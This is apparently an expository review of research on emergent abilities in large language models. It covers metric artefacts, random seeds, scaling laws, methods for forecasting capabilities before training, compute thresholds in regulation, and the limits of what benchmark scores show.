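In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that researchers had created many of the jumps by their choice of metric, or scoring rule.

1. As a model family grows, its loss per token falls smoothly. For illustration, they use a power law, loss(N) = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative.
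2. The probability of getting one token right therefore rises smoothly as well: p(N) = exp(−loss(N)).
3. Many benchmarks give credit only if the whole answer is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of getting all k tokens right is p^k.
4. Raising p to the power k turns a gradual rise into a steep one. If the test also has too few questions to catch a small model's rare successes, the early part of the curve looks like zero.
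5. A jump in the benchmark score is therefore compatible with steady improvement in the model.

For an answer of ten tokens, the arithmetic is:

| Accuracy per token | Chance of a fully correct answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five errors in an average ten-token answer, but the exact-match score only reaches 11%. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 removes another one and a half errors and brings the score to 60%. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 would have a 91% chance of getting no answers exactly right, so it would appear to have no ability.

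Multiple-choice tests have a different all-or-nothing rule. If a question has two options and the model's probability for the right one rises from 0.10 to 0.49, the grade stays at zero. A further rise to 0.51 earns full marks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a model has a continuous score Z and the benchmark reports how often Z exceeds a threshold τ. That frequency can change sharply even if Z changes smoothly.

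Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. With exact-match scoring, ability seemed to jump on the longer answers. The improvement became smooth when the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. This is good evidence for these tasks, because only the scoring or the number of questions changed.

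They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, where at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed any possible emergence. In a hand-labelled list of claimed emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. For LaMDA, whose outputs were available, the jumps under multiple-choice grading disappeared under the Brier score. This score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

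The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. If nearly all its tasks used them, nearly all its jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that many tasks have several metrics and the others showed no jumps. But their count relied on an "emergence score", which is roughly the total change in performance divided by the median change from one model size to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, shows how this score can miss a jump. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total change is 85 points and the median step is 10, which gives an emergence score of 8.5. This is below the cutoff, although most people would call the last step a jump.

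Schaeffer and colleagues conclude only that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they explicitly leave open whether others are real. Wei and colleagues had raised part of the issue in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that smaller models' loss on the correct answers was already improving while their task scores stayed near chance, but this didn't let them predict the model size at which the scores would start to rise.

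### Jumps that survive finer scoring

Some jumps remain even when researchers give partial credit. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives the example of converting words from the International Phonetic Alphabet, a task where even the loss on the correct answers, a continuous measure, has a large kink. The 2025 survey lists other tasks where changing the metric does not remove the discontinuities, including French-English translation and questions about the periodic table.

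*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the most systematic evidence. The researchers trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, using the same body of text, tokenizer and basic architecture. They compared pretraining loss with performance on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the maths test GSM8K. On these, models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then gradually improved.

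For the two exams, Du and colleagues checked whether the threshold came from all-or-nothing scoring. The probability that models gave to the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score did begin to improve earlier, but this didn't mean that the models had learned any answers. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 25% gets a Brier score of

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

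A lower Brier score is better, and before the threshold the models did no better than 0.75. A model that guesses confidently will usually do worse than 0.75, so its score can improve just because it stops being overconfident. This also weakens the LaMDA result, since a smooth improvement in the Brier score could hide a real threshold in what a model knows.

Du and colleagues propose redefining an emergent ability as one that models have only when their loss is below some threshold. This fits their results, but their threshold of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's log-perplexities. They tested models straight from pretraining, and the rule that equal loss means equal ability no longer holds after reinforcement learning, as GPT-4o and o3 illustrate.

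If loss follows a known curve, a threshold can be converted into a model size. Suppose that

loss(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the lowest loss that larger models can approach, and N₀ and α are positive constants fitted to earlier models. The loss then reaches a threshold η at

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A developer who knew the threshold η could calculate in advance how large a model had to be to cross it, but for a new ability, no one knows η until a model has crossed it. The curves that Du and colleagues found bend at the threshold rather than leap upwards, but they would still surprise a forecaster who had seen only the flat part.

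Others accept the metric argument but reply that the jumps still matter. Wei notes that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for a nearly right answer. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply once they are close to a metre high.

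Many useful tasks fail if any one part is wrong. A payment doesn't reach the recipient if one digit of the account number is wrong, and a long proof fails if one essential step is false. In longer tasks, a small improvement on each step can make a large difference to overall success. Suppose a task has 100 independent steps and the models attempting it can't correct their mistakes. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the whole task 0.6% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 37% of the time. A company could reasonably reject the first model and use the second with supervision. The jump in usefulness is therefore real, even if the underlying improvement was gradual. The same applies to dangerous tasks that require many steps to go right.

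Sceptics have also questioned whether the abilities are really new. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes one group's conclusion that the abilities result from a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. This may explain some of them. But a model that combines old skills to do a dangerous task is as much of a problem for a developer as one that has acquired a new skill.

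### The role of chance

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one training run per model size. Training also depends on a random seed, a number that determines things like the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) found that models of the same size can learn a task or fail at it depending on the seed.

Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models grew with size, so average performance rose fairly gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size. A researcher with one run per size could see either a jump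 or a gradual rise, depending on the seeds.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which is a continuous measure, so exact-match scoring did not produce them. They did find another kind of sharp threshold, a minimum size below which no model succeeded. Some models just above it did very well, but most models succeeded only at considerably larger sizes.

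Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large language models from scratch hundreds of times, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, and reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values. They then retrained it with 80 different seeds on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one still near zero and the other scoring 25% or more, which is at least as good as guessing. Above 20%, all the copies scored around 25% or higher. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level with only 10% MMLU questions.

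The two groups differed mainly in whether a copy had relearned to answer in multiple-choice format, so the experiment is better evidence about a shallow skill than about knowledge. It is also only a partial substitute for repeating pretraining. But it shows a problem with relying on loss. Across the 80 seeds, the distribution of the copies' overall training loss had a single smooth peak, with no sign of two groups, while the distribution of their loss on the MMLU questions had more than one peak.

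In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (June 2026) found a mechanism behind some of this randomness. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints, using ten seeds at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. One task gave a model a string followed by the same string without its last token, and the model had to supply that token. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. The time of learning varied from seed to seed, and larger models learned earlier on average.

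The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The run lasted 143,000 steps, and checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of it. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that draw on earlier tokens, each in its own pattern. One head had started to attend to the previous token and another to the part of the string that the model needed to copy.

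To test whether these patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint before it and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the next checkpoint. They left the rest of the earlier model unchanged. This recovered most of the gain on the task. They got similar results on three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. In these cases the jump comes from a change inside the model, and no choice of scoring rule could have produced it.

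But the tasks are simple, and all the models have fewer than a billion parameters. The main tests also used a single example of each task, because a model learned different examples at different times. On a benchmark with thousands of questions, many small jumps at different times could add up to a smooth curve. The study therefore makes it more plausible that sudden changes underlie smooth benchmark results, but it doesn't show that frontier models suddenly acquire complex abilities, such as designing an experiment.

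Abilities can also disappear during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which a tempting pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one, the answers to three example sums happen to be 1, 2 and 3, and the next sum is 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4 instead of 8. OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

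Wen and colleagues found similar swings when they measured the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so exact scoring doesn't explain them. Loss and results on ordinary benchmarks looked stable throughout. The swings may be peculiar to tests that set two ways of answering against each other, and the Pythia models did not lose their copying ability once they had it. But the swings had consequences beyond the toy tests. Wen and colleagues gave two OLMo3-32B checkpoints the same extra training in mathematics, then tested them on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The checkpoint taken after 4.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, which had done well on the toy tests, scored 36.3%, while the one taken after 4.9 trillion, which had done badly, scored 29.8%.

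### Smoothness in hindsight and prediction in advance

Schaeffer and colleagues give developers reason to use partial credit and enough questions to detect rare successes, because a flat exact-match score near zero is weak evidence that a model is making no progress. But finding a smooth curve after an ability has appeared is much easier than using one to predict it, and Wei knew of no substantial evidence that anyone could use smooth measures to predict exact-match scores. How well newer forecasting methods work is a separate question.

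Exact-match scoring magnifies forecasting errors, especially for long answers. Suppose a developer predicts that the next model will get 97% of tokens right and it actually gets 99%. For ten-token answers, the developer would expect 74% to be fully correct and find 90%, which is a tolerable error, but for 100-token answers, the developer would expect 5% and find 37%.

These figures also depend on the assumption that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. If a model gets 90% of tokens right in ten-token answers, the errors might all fall in one answer out of ten, leaving 90% of answers perfect, or each answer might contain exactly one error, leaving none perfect. A developer can't tell from per-token accuracy alone which of these is closer to the truth.

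It may also be unclear what to measure. A Windows on Theory post describes an experiment in which a network learned to tell whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even, a task called parity. Its error rate and loss both dropped abruptly, but the weights it gave to the relevant bits had been growing gradually. The researchers could track those weights because they had set the task and knew which bits mattered. No one has a comparable list of the components of original scientific research, for example, and the post points out that we may be unable to break a complex task into simpler parts before we have solved it.

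Random variation between training runs also makes new abilities harder to predict for a developer who can afford only one run at each size. Suppose that an ability appears in 20% of runs at each of three small sizes and in 90% of runs at full size. With one run at each small size, the developer has a 51% chance of seeing no sign of the ability (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and the full-size model would still have a 90% chance of having it. More small runs would help, but only if the developer already had a test for the ability.

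The order in which abilities appear is more regular. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic and more complex reasoning came late. The order was similar from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean the same order every time), although the timing varied. Tasks that combined several skills usually came after the separate skills, so a developer who sees the separate skills appear has some warning that the combination may follow.

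Liu and colleagues could also estimate how performance on a combined task changed over training without using any scores from that task. Their estimates accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. Each estimate used the model's scores on other tasks at the same point in training, so this was not quite forecasting. The method also used a measure of how similar the tasks were inside the model, which came from prompts that the model had answered correctly. It can therefore fill in a missing curve for a task that a model has learned, but in this form it can't be applied to a task that the model has never got right.

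## How well abilities can be forecast before a training run

Before a large training run, a developer usually predicts the loss the model will reach with the planned compute, then uses that loss to predict how well the model will do on a given task. Both predictions come from curves fitted to results from smaller models. The first prediction is much more reliable than the second.

### From compute to loss

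The most widely used scaling law for pretraining is

L = e + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant e is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited text. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. The constants A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly the terms shrink as N and D grow. Developers estimate all five constants by training many small models and finding the values that best fit the results.

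In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) fitted the formula to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and found e = 1.35, A = 205, B = 16,597, a = 0.283 and b = 0.435. For a model with 600 million parameters trained on 12 billion tokens of text, the formula gives a loss of 1.35 + 0.672 + 0.685, or about 2.71. Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by 0.12, and doubling the text would lower it by 0.18.

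Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model only by using less text. The loss is lowest when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b, because at that point shifting compute between model size and text no longer reduces it. If the developer keeps this balance as compute (C) grows, the loss above e shrinks in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)). With the constants above, the exponent is about −0.17, so ten times as much compute removes about a third of the loss above e.

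The formula treats every token as new text, and developers are running short of good new text. They can repeat old text or have a model paraphrase it. Qin and colleagues account for this by replacing D with D + ηD′, where D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens and η, between 0 and 1, is how much each helps compared with a new token. The benefit levels off as D′ grows, and sooner for larger models. The ordinary formula would therefore predict too low a loss for a run with a lot of repeated text.

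### From loss to performance

Loss is easier to predict than a benchmark score because it averages over a very large number of tokens, so oddities in individual predictions mostly cancel out. Pretraining also directly reduces loss. A benchmark score depends on far fewer questions, often with all-or-nothing scoring, and much of the dispute about sudden abilities stems from that scoring.

A multiple-choice score also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 40%. If it splits the remaining 60% evenly, the right answer has the highest probability and the model gets the question right. If it gives 50% to one of the wrong answers, it gets the question wrong, even though the loss on the right answer is the same in both cases.

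Developers can improve the forecast by measuring loss on the task's own answers instead of on general text. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) uses this task loss to predict accuracy from model size and the amount of training text. For two open models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the predictions were within 2 percentage points on four tasks, including MMLU, and 4 points off on average across all tasks. That is accurate enough for many planning decisions. However, the forecasts were for the models at the end of the first stage of pretraining, so they did not have to account for later training.

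### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, describes the best-known forecasts for a model that was at the frontier on release. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code by fitting the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, based on the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed). On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so progress is visible long before a model is useful. The forecast was accurate for a group of 23 problems of similar difficulty and nearly as good for most other groups,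 but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method only works for problems that the small models sometimes solve. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. Its forecast was impressive, but the small models already had the ability to a slight degree, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI could have forecast an ability of which those models showed no sign.

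The same report includes a task where extrapolating from earlier models would have failed. Hindsight neglect tests whether a model can judge a decision by what the person knew at the time. For example, someone who pays $50 for a 1% chance of winning $100 has made a bad bet, even if they win. OpenAI's earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 scored close to 100%. One plausible explanation is that small models mostly guess, somewhat better ones answer based on the outcome, and still better ones work out the odds.

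### How many tasks scale predictably

A few successful forecasts don't tell us how common predictable tasks are. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked again at 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good forecasts. For each task, they checked whether performance followed a simple curve as loss fell, such as

y = a × exp(c × x) + b

where y is performance, x is the loss on some reference text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, followed such a curve closely.

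The other 28 tasks were irregular in five ways. On some, larger models did worse, as with hindsight neglect before GPT-4. On others, performance rose then fell (or fell then rose), improved with so much scatter that the trend was of little use, or showed no trend. On the rest, performance stayed flat and then rose steeply, which Lourie, Hu and Cho call breakthrough scaling. An S-shaped curve describes these last tasks well once the rise has been observed, but it is difficult to fit from the flat part alone.

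The choice of reference text, on which researchers measure loss, can also change a forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, both groups of models followed the same curve when the reference text came from C4. When the reference text was code in 100 programming languages, C4 looked like much better training text than RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, RedPajama looked better when the reference text came from C4, but C4 looked better when the reference text was code.

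Each comparison used the same models and test scores, and only the models' positions along the loss axis changed. A model trained on little code will have a high loss on code, so its score on an everyday reasoning task will look surprisingly good for that loss. The choice of reference text could therefore change which of two training collections a developer picks, and Lourie, Hu and Cho know of no clear rule for choosing the text.

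They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, performance went up and down in one group's results and followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups' setups differed in several ways, including the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models covered too narrow a range of losses for a trend to show. The trend was clearer over the other group's wider range.

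The BoolQ case suggests that some of the 28 irregular tasks might look more regular with more or larger models. The 39% figure comes from one set of research models and benchmarks, so it is not an estimate of the share of abilities a frontier developer could forecast. But even with these well-known tests, researchers had to look at the results to find out which ones scaled predictably. Lourie, Hu and Cho describe scaling laws as unreliable "under current practice" and think better techniques may help.

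### Scaling laws in very small models

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of that unreliability to poorly tuned experiments. Before training, a developer must choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how much each update changes the model). Small models are very sensitive to these choices. Among randomly chosen settings, 7.9% brought a model with 4 million parameters close to its best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% for a model with 134 million.

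The researchers fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. With 4 combinations of settings per size, they could see no scaling law. With 16, the results were too noisy to fit one. A law was visible with 64 combinations, but it became accurate only with 256. Such a search is practical because the smallest models train in under an hour on a single chip. Training one model with a billion parameters takes about as much compute as training 65,000 of the smallest models.

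Tuning may also explain part of a disagreement about how to scale models. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than the amount of training text. In 2022, a team at DeepMind concluded that both should grow at the same rate. Companies that had followed the earlier advice had trained their models on too little text. Later research traced the disagreement to differences such as how each team counted parameters and tuned its small models.

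A well-fitted scaling law can still go wrong far beyond the data. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same kind of law to separate samples of 128 runs at each size, the curves agreed near the data but gave very different values for e. An invented example shows why this matters:

| Compute (smallest run = 1) | Loss if L = 1.0 + 2.0 × C^(−0.10) | Loss if L = 1.5 + 1.5 × C^(−0.14) |
| --- | --- | --- |
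| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| 100 | 2.26 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 1.80 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 1.72 |

A researcher whose runs covered only the top three rows could hardly tell these curves apart, but at a million times the compute they differ by more than 0.2. A difference of about that size on OpenAI's own code separates GPT-3.5 from models that do research mathematics.

The same problem came up when Lourie and colleagues compared two ways of arranging a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. The extrapolated curves eventually put the older design ahead if each design could have its own value of e, but the newer design stayed ahead if both had to share one value. The researchers chose the newer design, partly because it was easier to tune and did better at the sizes they had tested.

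Comparing models by their loss is mainly useful for improving them. Models trained on the same text tend to have equal abilities when their loss is equal, so a developer can choose the design that reaches a given loss with less compute, without having to predict any of those abilities. This method stops working when the training text changes, as it usually does between one frontier model and the next.

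### Methods meant to do better

Several newer methods try to get a signal about an ability before ordinary test scores show one.

Fine-tuning on a task can make an ability appear in a weaker model than it otherwise would. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues use this effect to forecast abilities. They fine-tune several small models on different numbers of examples from the task. With more examples, performance rises above chance in weaker models. They fit a curve to this shift and extrapolate back to almost no examples to estimate how capable a model must be to have the ability without fine-tuning.

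They tested this on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, where larger open models already had the ability, so they could check the predictions. In some cases the method correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. A fourfold increase is about a year's growth in pretraining compute, which Epoch AI puts at four to five times a year. The method needs suitable training examples, and its successes so far don't show that it would work for long agent tasks or across the much larger gap in compute over which OpenAI made forecasts for GPT-4.

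Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, instead run the model on an expert's written solution and record its predictions at each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the next step in someone else's solution. One proxy metric is how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely choices, with some tokens weighted more than others. Combining ten such measurements with eight weighting schemes gives 80 proxy metrics. The researchers pick the one that extrapolates best on the early part of the data.

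They used early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to predict its accuracy on ten benchmarks after about 18 times as much training. The proxies' average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for predictions from compute. But the proxies were best on only five of the ten benchmarks, and did better overall largely because they made fewer large errors. On OpenBookQA, a science test, the proxy was off by 6.9 points, while the prediction from compute was almost exactly right.

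All these checkpoints came from a single training run, so Patel and colleagues have not shown that the method can predict a large model's performance from small models. The ten benchmarks were also fairly simple multiple-choice tests. For harder reasoning tests, the researchers extrapolated the proxy metrics but did not use them to predict later accuracy. They haven't tried the method on agent tasks either. The method also can't directly test for the ability to solve a problem that no expert has solved, because there is no solution for the model to read.

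A developer can also look at what others have achieved with the same compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve to estimate the score that 98% of models stay below at any given amount of pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ operations, that score is an estimated 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard maths problems.

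Zhang and colleagues then fitted the curves to older models and checked them against newer ones. If a curve is right, 98% of the newer models should fall below it. The actual share differed from 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points, but this test is forgiving, since a flat line that ignored compute was off by only 3.6 points. The curves predicted newer models well on four benchmarks but not on maths. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on the hard maths problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data. The curves were checked only within the range of compute that the older models covered, so the results are weak evidence of how well they would work for a model larger than any before it. A boundary also describes what developers could achieve with a given amount of compute, and a particular model may fall well short of it.

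The most precise forecasts come from measurements of a model's internals. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, the kind of copying that Baherwani and colleagues traced to attention heads. The head that attends to the previous token usually forms first. Howe trained 30 very small transformers that differed only in their random seed. The time at which this head formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The head formed a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of the training run. Training loss predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead.

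Howe then tested the rule on new runs without changing it. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay between the warning and the ability, so Howe replaced the fixed delay with a ratio and predicted that the ability would appear after about 1.19 times as many steps as the warning. The ratio held in all five runs of a further test.

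The warning sign could also give false alarms. In a language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the sign appeared in all ten runs in which Howe had made induction impossible. Counting it only when the model's behaviour also showed an early change removed these false alarms. Howe could discover the problem only by training models that could not acquire the ability, whereas a frontier developer has a single run and no such models for comparison. Most abilities that worry developers also have no known precursor, and Howe's experiments cover only one simple ability.

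Proxy metrics and internal precursors provide warning signs during a training run, so they can help a developer decide whether to pause a run but not whether to start one. Fine-tuning and performance boundaries can inform the decision to start, but the evidence for them covers at most a modest increase in compute. All four methods require someone to name the ability in advance, so they would be little help with the new capabilities that Pachocki expects but can't identify.

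### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Some rules use training compute instead of forecasts of ability. The EU's AI Act and an executive order by President Biden, since revoked, used compute thresholds to pick out models for extra scrutiny. Epoch AI, in an article written with contributors from Google DeepMind, says compute was a reasonable stand-in for capability when the AI Act was drafted and pretraining took up 90% to 99% of training compute. It raises three objections to using compute this way now.

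The same amount of compute can have very different effects depending on how a developer uses it. OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% more compute to train than GPT-4o, the model Epoch AI believes it was based on, but it scored 77% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. o1 also generates more reasoning before it answers, so the extra training was not the only cause. Still, Epoch AI estimates that using the same compute for more pretraining would have barely changed the score.

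A developer can also use compute in ways that the usual count leaves out. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Counting only the small model's training leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. The third objection is that a model's abilities in use also depend on its tools and on how long it can work. Giving a model a code editor and web access can greatly increase its abilities without further training.

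These objections are more pressing now that Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that this figure includes post-training, so it doesn't leave out a large amount of reinforcement learning. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, points out that the strongest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

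Better algorithms change the constants in a scaling law, so a curve fitted to last year's methods will underestimate what the same compute can achieve this year. A developer can correct for this by fitting a new curve to small models trained with the new methods, but a regulator who sees only the total compute cannot.

Compute still has practical advantages. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, an auditor can check the figure afterwards, and the unit is the same for every company. Epoch AI therefore sees a role for compute in deciding which models to examine more closely. Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which would cover more models, including more of its own. A lower threshold would miss fewer capable models, but it would not make compute a better measure of what a model can do.

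### Forecasting the average

A common reply to these difficulties is that general progress is easier to predict than any one ability. Part of the argument is statistical. Suppose a developer forecasts scores on 40 tasks, each with a typical error of 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the average is 10/√40, or about 1.6 points.

Some evidence also suggests that scores on different benchmarks share a common trend. Zhang and colleagues found that three underlying factors accounted for about 95% of the variation between models across their six benchmarks, and that only the largest of the three clearly rose with compute. Pimpale and colleagues rely on a similar pattern when they use a common factor to forecast agent performance.

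But forecasting errors are rarely independent. If a new training method improves many abilities at once, most of the 40 forecasts will be too low. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the typical error of the average is 10 × √(0.3 + 0.7/40), or about 5.6 points, and adding more tasks would hardly reduce it.

This seems to have happened in 2024, when growth in the best score on Epoch AI's index sped up. Extending the previous two years' trend in a straight line would have predicted only about half of the growth in the next two years. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Forecasts can also be too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that measures of capability have not accelerated since the start of 2026 as much as the fall in OpenAI's loss has. Anyone who expected general ability to keep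 pace with loss would have forecast too much progress.

A trend in average scores is still the best basis for some decisions, such as how soon to have stronger safeguards ready. It is much less useful for predicting whether the next model could help someone make a biological weapon. If a model goes from 10% to 90% on one task out of 40 and stays the same on the rest, its average rises by only two points.

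## What a benchmark score shows and what it does not

Most forecasts of a model's capabilities predict benchmark scores, so even a perfect forecast is only as useful as the score it predicts. A score's usefulness depends largely on construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

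Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, discusses Claude Opus 4.5's score of 87% on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. When Anthropic released the model, it presented this score as a result for "graduate-level reasoning". One reader might take the score to mean that the model can write a research paper, and another that it can help with high-school homework, but these claims need very different evidence. Reuel considers even Anthropic's label too broad, because the test covers only three subjects and records which option the model picked, not whether it reasoned its way there.

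### From a score to a claim about ability

Suppose a model answers 90% of a benchmark's questions correctly, and someone concludes that it can do the kind of work the questions are about. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) breaks this kind of inference into steps and lists the conditions each one needs. The table adapts that scheme and adds a scoring step at the start. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI prices that relies on benchmark scores, checks scoring separately.

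| Step | Conclusion | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring | The model got 90% of these questions right | The answer key and the grading are correct |
| Generalisation | It would get about 90% of new questions of the same kind right | The model has not seen the questions, and they are a large and fair sample |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other tests of the same ability | The result does not depend on the format or the testing setup |
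| Conceptualisation | It has the ability | The questions cover what the ability consists of |
| Use | It can do the work | The conditions of the job do not change the result |

Ordinary statistics can handle part of the generalisation step. If the 90% comes from 200 randomly chosen questions, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/200) ≈ 0.042). But benchmark questions are rarely a random sample. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Because of the ban, its organisers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

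Separate evidence for each step of an inference may still not support the whole inference. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an example from legal research. One study might find that a model answers legal questions well when given the relevant text. Another might find that a law firm's memos contain few errors after its lawyers have reviewed the model's drafts. Both studies could be sound without showing that a high benchmark score leads to good memos, because the law firm tested a different system on different tasks. Companies that sold legal research tools made a similar unsupported inference when they advertised that the tools' design prevented hallucinations (invented facts). A later evaluation found that the tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

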